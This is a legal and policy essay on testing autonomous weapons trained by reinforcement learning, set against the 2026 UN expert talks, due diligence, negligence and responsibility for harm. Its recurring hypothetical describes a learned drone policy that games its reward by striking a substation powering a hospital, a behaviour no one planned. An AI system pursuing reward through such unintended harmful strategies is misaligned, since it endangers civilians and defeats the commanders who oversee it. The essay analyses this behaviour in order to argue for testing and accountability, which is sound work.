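Common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions binds nearly every state, in peace as well as war. If it includes a duty of due diligence, as Goussac and Liivoja hold, the care it requires depends on what a state knows and can do. A state that trained its drones by reinforcement learning knows that training can produce behaviour nobody planned and can use its own simulator to look for it, while a state that buys finished drones abroad may be able to do little more than demand the seller's test records and run some trials.

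Common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions requires states to respect and ensure respect for "the present Convention", but the four Conventions mostly protect the wounded, prisoners and civilians in enemy hands. The rules on choosing targets are in Additional Protocol I and customary law. The Protocol repeats the duty for its own parties, and the ICRC considers that the duty extends to all of international humanitarian law. A state outside the Protocol that rejected the ICRC's view could argue that Common Article 1 does not apply to how it tests target selection.

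Article 57 of the Protocol requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that their targets are military objectives, and to take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods. Many states outside the Protocol accept the core of these duties as customary law. Commanders who launch the radar drones leave the final choice of target to the policy, so they can verify targets only if they know how the policy chooses. In September 2026, a speaker for Utrecht University and the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security argued before the UN expert group on autonomous weapons that predictability is implicit in the rules on precautions and proportionality, because both presume that an attacker can foresee an attack's effects (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026, automatic and unofficial transcript).

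The word "feasible" limits the duty. The UN protocol on incendiary weapons defines feasible precautions as those that are practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including military considerations. A commander under fire cannot commission 30,000 simulated attacks, but may be able to choose another weapon. If a missile aimed at a known radar is available, launching untested drones near a hospital is hard to justify. If only the drones are available, the rule on choosing weapons gives civilians less protection, although the commander must still cancel an attack expected to cause them excessive harm. Article 57 therefore gives commanders good reason to demand test results, but it does not directly require procurement officials to order the tests.

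### What the UN experts set out to agree

The expert group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties. From 2024 to 2026 it met formally for 30 days to work on elements of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapon systems, or LAWS. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December 2025, put legal reviews and testing under one heading. Under the draft, states "should" conduct legal reviews, described in almost the same words as Article 36, and should review later modifications that have a "significant impact" on how a weapon selects and engages targets or on its anticipated effects. They should also make sure that people understand the weapon's capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects, including through "realistic simulations of their use in operational environments".

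The draft would also have applied to states outside the Protocol. But it treated testing as a way to understand the weapon and did not require the legal reviewer to use the results, so a state could have followed both clauses without its test team and lawyer communicating.

By the last week of talks, the clause on legal reviews used "must", and the United States asked the group to delete the word. Turkey, also outside the Protocol, objected to language taken from Article 36. The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, tied the clause to each state's own legal obligations, and India suggested saying "existing" obligations to make this clearer. Ukraine thought the objectors were exaggerating the danger. It pointed out that some states outside the Protocol have effective reviews while some parties have none, and it described reviews as an emerging standard that the clause might help develop.

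### The dispute over realistic simulations

On 2 September the draft mentioned simulations without calling them realistic. Australia wanted "realistic" restored because realistic simulations give users confidence in a weapon and inform their judgement. Mexico wanted tests to reflect the unpredictability of combat, and Ukraine said that simulations must reproduce the actual circumstances of use. The United Kingdom asked whether simulation was necessary in every case, since a state may be able to establish a weapon's performance by other means. It proposed adding "when necessary". Spain wanted to refer only to testing and evaluation.

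The British point is sound for simple weapons, such as a mine that engineers can test with weights. But the radar drones learned their behaviour in a simulator, and live trials alone would be far too few to reveal a rare strategy, so their makers could hardly claim that simulation was unnecessary. The phrase "when necessary" is a problem because the state that wants the weapon would decide when simulation is needed.

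Utrecht University and the Asia Pacific institute worried instead that a state could test in a narrow range of settings unlike those where it would use the weapon, because the draft no longer required tests in "variable" environments. They proposed "representative and anticipated" environments, with simulation as one method among others. The wording would affect what testers could learn about the drones, even if they logged every object struck.

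| Wording | Tests that would satisfy it | Would they show the attack on the substation? |
|---|---|---|
| "Realistic" simulations | An accurate model of a single town | Only if a substation is within reach there |
| "Variable" environments | Many kinds of town, weather and traffic | Very probably |
| "Representative and anticipated" environments | The kinds of town where forces expect to fight | Yes, if substations are within reach in those towns |
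| Simulations "when necessary" | Whatever the state considers necessary | That depends on the state |

As Ukraine explains it, "realistic" would mean nearly the same as "representative", but a government could read the word more narrowly. None of these wordings would require engineers to include a hospital's electricity supply in the simulator. A clause requiring tests to represent the people and objects that IHL protects would help civilians more than any of these adjectives.

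States on both sides of the treaty debate supported realistic testing. On 3 September Russia, which opposes new binding rules, called the testing clause too complicated and proposed a shorter one that included realistic simulations in the expected operational environment, according to the United Nations transcript for that afternoon.

### Which modifications need a review

States also argued about which modifications to a weapon should require a review. By September, the draft had changed "significant" to "substantial", and Mexico and Belgium were uneasy about the new word. The United Kingdom preferred "material" because it said the term was more familiar to lawyers who review weapons. The chair used "material" throughout the next draft because he found "substantially" ambiguous, according to the UN transcript. Stop Killer Robots had wanted to delete "significant" without replacing it because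 it feared that any such qualifier would invite permissive readings.

The lighter airframe brings more substations within the drones' reach, and all three adjectives would probably lead to the same answer for these drones if somebody measures the effect.

The United Kingdom also found a flaw in the drafting. The clause was about whether a modification complied with IHL, but a reviewer needs to know whether forces can use the modified weapon lawfully. A lighter airframe, for example, violates no rule by itself, whether or not the modified weapon can be used lawfully.

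The United States said it could not accept the clause, and Russia called what was apparently the same clause redundant. Brazil recalled an earlier American suggestion to refer to substantial changes in the circumstances in which forces can lawfully use the weapon. That test would cover the new airframe, because the drones could no longer lawfully attack in some towns where they had been safe to use before. But the test is circular, because a state would have to work out the legal effect of a change before it knew whether to review the change.

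American policy already does much of this, since Directive 3000.09 requires retesting after changes. But the government can rewrite or waive its own directive more easily than it could escape an international commitment. *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (Human Rights Watch, 2026) does not list the modifications clause among the late cuts, so some version of it may have survived.

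### The loss of predictability

The chair's draft of July 2026 required the functions that identify, select and engage targets to be adequately predictable and reliable. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC called this essential to meaningful human control. It considered that the requirement, together with a ban on using weapons whose effects nobody could anticipate and limit, put the existing prohibition on indiscriminate attacks into practice.

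Other delegations worried about the standard. The United Arab Emirates asked how predictable and reliable a weapon would have to be, and the United Kingdom noted that these terms are technical and have no distinct legal meaning. Australia, France, Japan and Singapore wanted a qualifier such as "adequately" or "sufficiently", which would have made the requirement easier to accept but no easier to measure. An academic from Nottingham University offered definitions, including one of reliability as the probability that a weapon functions correctly. Testers could measure reliability under that definition, but the drones could score very well because they strike the substation accurately every time.

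The chair removed explainability on 3 September, to the regret of Chile and Stop Killer Robots. The report the group adopted by consensus the next day also omits predictability, reliability and traceability, according to Human Rights Watch, which names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening widely supported provisions. The final text also omits references to design and development and to ethical considerations, and it covers only IHL instead of all international law. The omission of design and development is serious for learned weapons, because engineers can correct a reward function most easily before training.

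The adopted report keeps some of the substance of the December draft. The United Nations' transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records the chair, in den Bosch, presenting the report to a preparatory meeting for the November conference. He said that its measures for reducing risk rest on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. The December draft had called for states to ensure that these things "are understood", but the chair changed this because he thought actual understanding was difficult to ensure. The new wording is weaker, because a good log would make it possible to understand the drones' attack on the substation even if nobody at the ministry had opened the log.

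Deleting the words does not change the underlying law. If Utrecht University and the Asia Pacific institute are right, an attacker must still be able to foresee an attack's effects, whatever the group's report calls this. Both institutions had doubted the value of listing the terms and preferred to put their substance into the other clauses. For traceability, they proposed that states keep records, such as operational logs, from which investigators could reconstruct how a weapon had functioned. For the drones, such a rule would be more useful than the word "traceable". However, the deletion lets opponents of a predictability standard argue that states considered one and declined to adopt it.

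A Russian proposal to restore language from the group's 2019 report addressed unexpected behaviour more directly. It would have required states to consider the risk of civilian casualties when designing, testing and deploying these weapons and, "as appropriate", the risks of unintended engagements and loss of control. A tester who took this seriously would look for strategies like the attack on the substation, but a state could also comply by writing a paragraph about these risks in a risk register.

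The most specific recent wording is outside the convention, in REAIM's *Pathways to Action* (2026), which came from a series of summits on military AI. It calls on states to link systems to the defined uses for which they have tested and validated them, which is close to the middle view of weapons reviews. It also asks states to consider the risks of unanticipated, emergent behaviour, but like the UN elements it is not a treaty.

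### What legal force the elements have

France and Portugal reminded the other delegations that they were not negotiating a treaty. The group's mandate was to formulate elements "without prejudging" the nature of any instrument. Its report recommends that the parties endorse the elements, without prejudice to later discussions, and decide by consensus how the group's work should continue. A state that ignores the passage on testing therefore breaks no new rule, but it may still violate existing law.

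According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey said on the last afternoon that it joined the consensus on the understanding that the elements create no obligations and that "must" refers only to duties a state already has. It added that its acceptance did not mean it regarded the rules as customary law, and that each state would conduct the legal reviews in paragraph 37 according to its own obligations. Lawyers sometimes cite consensus texts as evidence of what states believe the law to be. Turkey's statement makes this text weak evidence of a customary duty to conduct reviews, and even weaker evidence of a duty to test. Ukraine may still be right that the elements will shape practice, since defence ministries can adopt a standard without accepting it as binding.

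Earlier drafts of the text said that states "shall refrain" from making or acquiring autonomous weapons that cannot be used in compliance with IHL. This rule would have supported reviews, because Article 36 obliges a state to determine whether a weapon is lawful but does not expressly forbid it to buy one it finds unlawful. The chair dropped the rule on 3 September because some delegations would not accept "shall", which is treaty language, and "should" might have weakened existing duties. Germany regretted the deletion and said that the issue must be part of future negotiations.

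### The Review Conference of November 2026

The convention's parties had to decide at their Seventh Review Conference what to do with the elements. Russia told the preparatory meeting that IHL already applies fully to weapons that use AI. It saw no convincing case for further restrictions, thought that such weapons could reduce harm, and wanted each state to decide its own forms of human control. The United States also considers existing law sufficient, according to The Straits Times' *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*. Both governments can support good testing while opposing a treaty that would let others judge whether they had done enough.

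Austria replied that another mandate only to discuss the subject would solve nothing, and that differing national interpretations could undermine the law. The concern about interpretations is valid for testing, because two states can now draw opposite conclusions about the drones from the same log and both claim to have followed Article 36. By September, 76 states supported negotiations, including 70 of the convention's parties, a majority. Khaama Press reported that Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiating a binding instrument.

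The conference decides by consensus, so a majority was not enough. It gave the experts a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument on how IHL applies to autonomous weapons, and to recommend its legal form in 2028, according to A News. Some delegations rejected the word "negotiate", so the parties settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said that a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one and again asked for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons.

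States that want a treaty could take the subject from Geneva to the UN General Assembly, which does not need consensus. In October, 163 states backed a resolution in one of the Assembly's committees that called for negotiations on an instrument. A treaty made in the Assembly could include the references to predictability and reliability that the experts removed. But it would bind only the states that joined, so the governments that opposed a mandate to negotiate in Geneva could stay out.

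## Whether fielding without adequate testing is negligent

The UN experts left each state to decide how much testing is enough. A state could therefore field the radar drones after a few trials without breaking any specific rule about tests, and still be careless. In most legal systems, people are negligent if they fail to take the care that a reasonable person in their position would have taken. To get compensation, victims usually also have to prove that the carelessness caused their loss. This can be difficult with untested weapons, because the state can argue that the tests it skipped would have found nothing.

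### Due diligence as a duty to try

Many rules of international law require due diligence, which means making a proper effort, whether or not it succeeds. The International Court of Justice (2007) explained this in the case Bosnia and Herzegovina brought against Serbia over the genocide at Srebrenica. Parties to the Genocide Convention must use "all means reasonably available" to prevent genocide. What this requires depends on the case, especially on the state's influence over the people likely to commit the crime. The duty begins when the state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk. Serbia had close political, military and financial ties with the Bosnian Serb army and, in the Court's view, did nothing. The possibility that a full effort might also have failed was no defence.

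The judges said they were not setting a rule for every treaty with a duty to prevent something, but the Court has since used the same standard elsewhere. The legal scholar Caroline Foster identifies the 2007 passage as one of the authorities for the Court's 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. That opinion discusses scientific information, international standards, states' differing capabilities and precaution under the heading of due diligence.

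Argentina's case against Uruguay over a pulp mill on their border river is a closer analogy for weapons testing. The International Court of Justice (2010) held that a state does not exercise due diligence if it plans works liable to affect the river without assessing their impact. The assessment must come before the project begins, and monitoring must continue, where necessary, for as long as the plant runs. The state must also enforce its rules and supervise private operators. But the Court left each state to decide what the assessment should contain, based on the project's size and likely harm.

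By analogy, a state that fielded the drones without testing what they attack would fail in its duty, while a state that ran some tests would have a much better defence. Courts may be reluctant to judge how good those tests were, such as whether a simulator should have included a civilian power grid. In the mill case, Argentina and the mill's owner had used different computer models of the river's flow, and the Court saw no need to examine the scientific validity of either in detail.

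The analogy is weaker on the consequences of skipping an assessment. *Procedure and Substance in International Environmental Law*, an essay from the European Society of International Law, notes that the Court did not hold that a procedural failure necessarily violates the duty to prevent harm. In 2007 the Court held that a state breaches its duty to prevent genocide only if genocide happens. If the same rule applied to weapons, a state that skipped its tests would have breached no duty if no harm followed. Article 36 is stricter, because a state breaches it by adopting a weapon without a review, even if nobody is hurt.

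### What care would mean for the state, the reviewer and the manufacturer

Due diligence requires more of those with more influence, and the state that buys the radar drones has the most. It can refuse to pay until the test reports list every object the drones struck and every object they could have struck. It can have its own engineers repeat some of the manufacturer's runs, and it can collect the logs of the first real attacks. Even a small state looking to buy finished drones abroad can turn them down if the seller refuses to show the log.

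A reviewing lawyer has little power over the engineering. Reasonable care would mean asking what the drones attack, what the simulator leaves out, and whether engineers have retrained the policy since the tests. A careful reviewer who gets no answers refuses approval or limits it, and records why. If a superior then overrules the reviewer, or allows too little time for anyone to read the log, most of the fault lies with the superior.

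The manufacturer often knows things that nobody else does, because its engineers wrote the reward function and have the training scores. Once the scores rise above 32, the most that attacks on the radars alone could earn, a reasonable engineer would find out why and tell the buyer. A company might prefer to keep such details secret, but a state that never asked for them could not easily use that secrecy as an excuse. In the pulp mill case, the International Court of Justice expected states to monitor private operators as well as public ones.

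### State responsibility, war crimes and compensation

Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for everything its armed forces do and requires it, where appropriate, to pay compensation for violations. The state's forces launched the drones, so the strike on the substation is the state's act, even if it surprised everyone in the chain of command and no guilty officer is identified. But for the state to be liable, the strike must also violate a rule. The proportionality rule concerns the harm an attacker expects, so a strike whose harm surprised the attacker may be lawful.

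The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) tried General Stanislav Galić for the shelling and sniping of Sarajevo. According to the tribunal's summary of the judgment, *The Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003), the judges asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's circumstances, making "reasonable use of the information available", could have expected excessive civilian casualties. For learned weapons, this standard creates a bad incentive to skip testing, because a commander whose state tested the drones well can read that they prefer substations and has to expect the hospital to lose power, while a commander whose state ran no tests has no such information.

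Skipping tests would help to excuse an attack, unless judges treated information as available when the state could easily have obtained it. The duty to do everything feasible to verify targets supports this broader reading of "available" in a case against the state. The reading is harder to apply to an officer in the field who had no part in procurement.

The difference between recklessness and negligence matters for war crimes. Reckless people know of an unjustified risk and take it, while negligent people may never have noticed a risk that a reasonable person would have seen. ICTY judges held that recklessly attacking civilians counts as attacking them "wilfully", but that negligence is not enough. The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, is stricter. Unless another provision applies, Article 30 requires the accused to mean to cause a consequence or be aware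 that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. The court's judges have generally read this to exclude recklessness. Case Matrix Network, which publishes guidance on proving international crimes, says recklessness may be insufficient under the Statute for attacks on protected buildings.

An official who carelessly failed to order tests has therefore committed no war crime under either standard. Someone who has read the test logs is in a different position. Suppose a commander knows that the drones struck a substation in all 100 test runs in which they could reach one, and that the substation in the next town supplies a hospital. The commander is then aware that the strike will occur in the ordinary course of events, though a prosecutor would still have to prove that the commander knew the civilian harm would be clearly excessive. If the drones had made such a strike in only one of 1,000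 runs, the commander would know only of a risk, which might be recklessness in the ICTY's sense but would probably fall short of Article 30.

Under the Rome Statute, a military commander can also be criminally responsible for failing to act when they should have known that subordinates were committing crimes. This is close to a negligence standard, but it applies only when a subordinate commits a crime, which a drone cannot do.

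People usually seek compensation for negligence through civil claims, but American law makes these hard to bring against weapons makers. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the father of a Marine helicopter co-pilot who drowned after a crash argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. A majority of the US Supreme Court held that a contractor is not liable under state law for a design defect in military equipment if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the contractor warned the government of any dangers that only the contractor knew about.

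The makers of the radar drones might struggle to show that the government had approved the feature that caused the harm. The Supreme Court gave the example of an official who orders stock helicopters by model number. The government has no significant interest in which way the hatches open, so the contractor's defence would not cover harm caused by the hatch design. A specification that asks only for silent radars and few lost drones likewise leaves open how the drones choose targets. The defence would be much stronger if officials had examined the trained policy and accepted it along with its test log.

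The condition about warnings gives the government limited protection, because American courts have tended to apply it to dangers the contractor actually knew about, not those it should have discovered. A company that never investigated its high training scores would have no known danger to warn about.

Victims of combat face a further obstacle in American law, which makes an exception for the combat activities of the armed forces. In *Koohi v. United States*, a federal appeals court relied on that exception in 1992 to reject claims over the Iranian airliner that the USS Vincennes shot down in 1988, including claims against companies that had made the ship's air-defence system. The hospital's patients would probably lose for the same reason, however careless the tests had been. Strict liability, under which victims need not prove carelessness, would help them only if lawmakers also removed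 the exception.

### Four versions of the strike

Whether anyone was careless, and whether it mattered, depends on what the state knew and could have found out. The table shows both answers for four versions of the radar case.

| What happened before fielding | Did the state breach its duty of care? | Did the breach cause the strike? |
|---|---|---|
| Tests showed the strategy and officials ignored it | Yes | Yes, because engineers could have removed or blocked the strategy |
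| Nobody ran cheap tests that would have shown it | Yes | Very probably, and investigators can check |
| Thorough tests missed it | No, if the state also watched for problems afterwards | There was no breach |
| No known method could have found it | Yes, if it ran no tests or if fielding was careless in itself | Skipping the tests did not, but fielding the drones did |

### Defects that officials already know about

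If officials saw the substation strategy in the test log and fielded the drones anyway, they clearly breached their duty of care, because retraining the policy or installing the 150-metre rule would have been a small burden. Causation is nearly as clear, because installing the rule or leaving the drones in storage would have prevented the strike.

Something similar happened with the Patriot, an American air-defence system that can detect and engage targets largely automatically. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries fired on coalition aircraft in two incidents, killing three crew members. In a third, the crew of an American aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy system and attacked it. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary, found that the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft had "performed very poorly". The board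 was not surprised, because the same weakness had appeared in many training exercises. It was puzzled that the problem had never attracted enough support for a robust fix.

The Patriot followed rules written by people, not a learned strategy, but the case shows how a result can appear repeatedly in exercises without anyone correcting it, and how a rare fault becomes likely in heavy use. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions among some 60 Patriot units, and the board thought Patriots could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times as a result. If one observation in a million led to a wrongful engagement, three million observations would lead to three on average.

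Even here, investigators often lacked the data to identify exact causes, and the incidents generally involved complex chains of failures, according to the Defense Science Board. Fox News reported that the loss of the British aircraft was blamed on faulty identification. A British board of inquiry also criticized the Patriot's criteria for recognizing radar-homing missiles. These criteria covered many types of missile from around the world, and the British jet matched them as it descended towards its base. The Defense Science Board added that crews had learned to trust largely automatic software meant for heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq they faced nine missiles and thousands of friendly flights.

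A spokesman for Raytheon, which makes the Patriot, told SpaceNews that the board's report confirmed that the system had performed as designed. That claim would help a contractor show that its equipment conformed to approved specifications, which is one condition of the *Boyle* defence. It does not excuse officials who chose the design or did not address the identification problem.

Those officials could point out that the Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and that the coalition feared chemical warheads. Withholding the batteries until somebody fixed the identification system might have cost more lives. But the board recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft and more control for operators. Fielding the Patriot could have been reasonable even if fielding it without those precautions was careless. The board accused nobody of negligence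 in its published summary.

### The price of a cheap test

In the second version of the radar case, nobody knew of the strategy because nobody kept a proper log. Judge Learned Hand proposed a way to decide such cases in *United States v. Carroll Towing* in 1947, after a barge with no attendant aboard broke loose in New York harbour and sank. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if:

B < P × L

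Here B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss. Precautions rarely eliminate a risk, so P is best understood as the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability of harm.

Suppose a proper log and 30,000 simulated attacks cost $200,000. Engineers think there is a 1 in 50 chance that a policy trained this way has learned a strategy that endangers hospital patients, and the tests have an 80 per cent chance of finding such a strategy in time for engineers to remove it. The tests therefore lower the probability of harm by 0.02 × 0.8, or 0.016. If the strategy would kill 20 patients during the campaign, the loss is $200 million at $10 million per life. P × L is then $3.2 million, 16 times the cost of the tests. Omitting them would be negligent unless the chance of such a strategy were below about 1 in 800.

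The result depends heavily on the value assigned to a human life. In Iraq, the US military made condolence payments of up to $2,500 for a death, as expressions of sympathy rather than a measure of what a life was worth. A ministry that nevertheless valued the 20 patients' lives at $2,500 each would calculate a loss of $50,000, and P × L would be only $800. The formula also leaves out the fact that the ministry saves the $200,000 while the patients, who never agreed to the arrangement, bear the risk.

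The formula also does not match IHL. Under the proportionality rule, an attacker cannot count money saved on tests as a military advantage. The ICTY held in Galić that the ban on making civilians the object of attack has no exception for military necessity, so no saving could justify breaking it. The probability P is also mostly guesswork, and a state that keeps poor logs will have few examples to estimate it from. The formula is still useful for showing that some tests are so cheap that almost any plausible figures would justify them.

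Causation is easier to prove here than in many negligence cases because investigators can run the omitted tests afterwards, if they have the same policy and simulator. If the drones strike the substation in all 100 runs in which they can reach it, the state can hardly argue that a proper log would have shown nothing. It could still argue that officials would have ignored the result, but that amounts to admitting worse carelessness. Deleting the policy after the strike would make this check impossible, so the duty to keep records would matter a great deal in a compensation case.

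### Thorough tests that miss the strategy

Suppose instead that the drones attack substations only under a rare combination of weather, traffic and radar activity, which occurs once in 10,000 attacks. The state logs everything, varies the towns and runs 30,000 test attacks. There is a 5 per cent chance that the combination never occurs in these tests, and it doesn't. The state has done what due diligence requires, because the duty concerns its effort and not the outcome. A claimant could say that 100,000 runs would probably have exposed the strategy, but almost any test programme that missed something would probably have found it with more runs.

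The duty continues after fielding, as it did for the pulp mill. If an analyst reports after the third operation that a drone destroyed a substation for no apparent reason, the state has to investigate. If it does nothing and the drones do it again, then even a state that was blameless at fielding is close to the position of officials who ignored a test result.

Under this analysis, nobody is at fault for the deaths of patients in the first such strike. Some people will find that unacceptable, but it ordinarily follows when a duty concerns conduct rather than results. A state could still choose to compensate the patients' families without admitting fault.

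### If no test could have helped

In the last version, the enemy invents a new kind of jamming after the drones enter service, and the altered signals happen to make the policy attack substations. No tester could have simulated a technique that did not exist. If the state ran no tests at all, it breached its duty to test, but tests would not have revealed this behavior, so the breach does not appear to have caused the attacks.

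The International Court of Justice treated Serbia in much this way. It found a breach without deciding whether a proper effort would have stopped the killing. Compensation required a sufficiently direct and certain causal link, and the court found none because nobody had shown that Serbia's influence would have been enough to prevent the killing. According to the court's summary, it decided by thirteen votes to two that a declaration of Serbia's failure was appropriate and that compensation was not. A state that fielded untested drones could likewise be found in breach without owing compensation.

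The more convincingly skeptics of weapons reviews argue that no test could expose a complex weapon's strategies, the easier it becomes for a state to say that skipping the tests made no difference.

They can reply that the careless act was fielding the drones. A driver who sets out in fog too thick to see through can't be blamed much for failing to look, but is still to blame for driving. If the state had kept the drones in storage, they would not have struck the substation, so fielding them was a cause of the strike. How much harm fielding them caused still depends on what the state would have done otherwise. If its air force would have bombed the same substation, the hospital would have lost power anyway.

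The reply works only if fielding the drones was unreasonable given what the state knew, and nobody foresaw the new jamming. Whether the danger was foreseeable, though, depends on how specifically one describes it. Nobody could have foreseen that this signal would redirect drones to a substation, but any engineer who trains a policy on a reward knows that it may choose targets in unplanned ways. Courts have not always required claimants to show that a defendant could foresee the exact chain of events. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a boy knocked a paraffin lamp into a manhole that workmen had left unattended, and an explosion burned him badly. The House of Lords held that it did not matter that the explosion was unforeseeable, because burns were a foreseeable danger of the lamps.

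The foreseen danger can be described too broadly, however. If it were enough to foresee that something might go wrong, every accident with a learned weapon would be negligent, as would most accidents with ordinary ones. A better test is whether the state had reason to think the danger was serious and had no way to estimate or contain it. A state that used the drones only with the 150-metre rule would have contained much of the danger from the new jamming, even without foreseeing the jamming. But a state would have a weak defence if it let the drones choose targets freely in a town full of civilians, knowing that it couldn't predict their choices.

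### Urgency, worse alternatives and the state of the art

A government at war may argue that it had no time to test. Urgency can count toward the burden B in Hand's formula. Suppose that crewed aircraft would have to attack the radars until the drones were ready, and would lose one pilot every 28 days. If a life is valued at $10 million, each day of delay costs about $357,000. The tests are worth $3.2 million and cost $200,000 to run, so they remain worthwhile if they delay the drones by no more than eight days. A fast simulator can run 30,000 attacks in ten hours, so urgency is a good reason to shorten the tests but not to skip them. The need is also rarely urgent in every town at once, so commanders could start in places where the drones cannot reach a substation.

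A stronger defence is that refusing to use untested drones could kill more civilians if the only alternative is an old bomb that often misses. Suppose that 1,000 attacks with the bombs would kill 60 civilians and that the drones' known errors would kill 20. An undiscovered strategy would have to kill more than 40 civilians in 1,000 attacks to make the drones worse, and a commander might reasonably judge that unlikely. But without any tests the commander doesn't know that the drones' ordinary errors would kill only 20, so even this defence requires some testing. The state could also limit the harm from a wrong judgment by fielding a few drones at first and comparing what they strike with what it expected.

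Manufacturers can also argue that nobody could have done better with the knowledge of the time. European product liability law recognizes a defence of this kind for defects that scientific and technical knowledge could not yet reveal. For a weapon, it matters whether no method existed to find the defect or armed forces did not use one. Judge Hand addressed that difference in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tug owners did not supply radios then, but Hand held that an entire industry can lag behind available technology, and that common practice does not settle what care requires.

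Few states are known to conduct weapons reviews, so common practice sets a low standard for radar drones. Yet researchers published methods for guided search years ago, and logging the objects within reach requires no new science. A state could cite the limits of the state of the art to excuse missing the new jamming, but not to excuse missing the simple habit of attacking nearby substations. The Department of Defense left reinforcement learning out of its 2024 manual on operational tests until procedures matured. An official who blames a failure on immature test methods also has to explain why the weapon was mature enough to use.

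### Whether anyone is responsible

Philosophers have debated a related problem called the responsibility gap. In his 2007 article *Killer Robots*, Robert Sparrow argued that a war can be fought justly only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths it causes. He thought that the programmer cannot control or predict what a truly autonomous weapon will choose, that blaming the commander becomes unfair as the weapon's autonomy grows, and that nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. He concluded that using such weapons would be unethical, but he accepted that it would be fair to blame designers for deaths caused by their negligence.

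That exception covers many cases. When officials ignore the test log or nobody orders a cheap test, people have made identifiable mistakes, and the drones' autonomy does not excuse them. The gap remains for strategies that thorough tests miss or that no test could find.

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller replied to Sparrow in *Just War and Robots' Killings* in 2016. They compared weapons with other engineered products, which are never perfectly reliable and which society permits if their failure rate is tolerable. When a product fails within that tolerance, there may be nobody to blame, but they did not think this made its use wrong. They thought a weapon should be judged by whether it distributes risk fairly, especially to civilians, and that governments have a responsibility to regulate how companies design and make it.

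Simpson and Müller's reply works when a state has tested thoroughly, because the state can say what rate of unlawful attacks it has ruled out and defend that rate. The reply helps much less if no method can estimate how often the drones will attack unlawfully, because nobody can then show that the rate is tolerable. For such weapons, Simpson and Müller's condition and Sparrow's objection lead to nearly the same practical conclusion, that the state should not field them where civilians would bear the risk.

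Later writers have looked for responsibility in the decision to deploy. Johannes Himmelreich argued in 2019 that commanders have control over the harm because it depends on their order to launch, even if the weapon makes choices afterwards. This fits the reply that fielding was the careless act. But it is harsh to blame a commander who received drones with a signed approval and no warning, and more of the blame then belongs to whoever approved them.

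Isaac Taylor argued in 2021 that groups such as armed forces and companies can be responsible for harm that no single member can fairly be blamed for. The Patriot's identification problem looks like a case of this. Many people saw it in exercises, and each could assume that fixing it was someone else's job. International law already holds states responsible for their forces, so it can cover this kind of failure even when criminal law cannot.

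But group responsibility may do little to make any engineer or official more careful. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, also writing in 2021, distinguished gaps in blame after the event from a failure to make people aware beforehand of what they are responsible for. A defence ministry could address the second problem by requiring a named official to sign for each untested condition before a commander may use the drones in it. The official would have to ask what the drones might attack in a town with a substation, and if the official signed without an answer, a later investigator would know who had accepted the risk.
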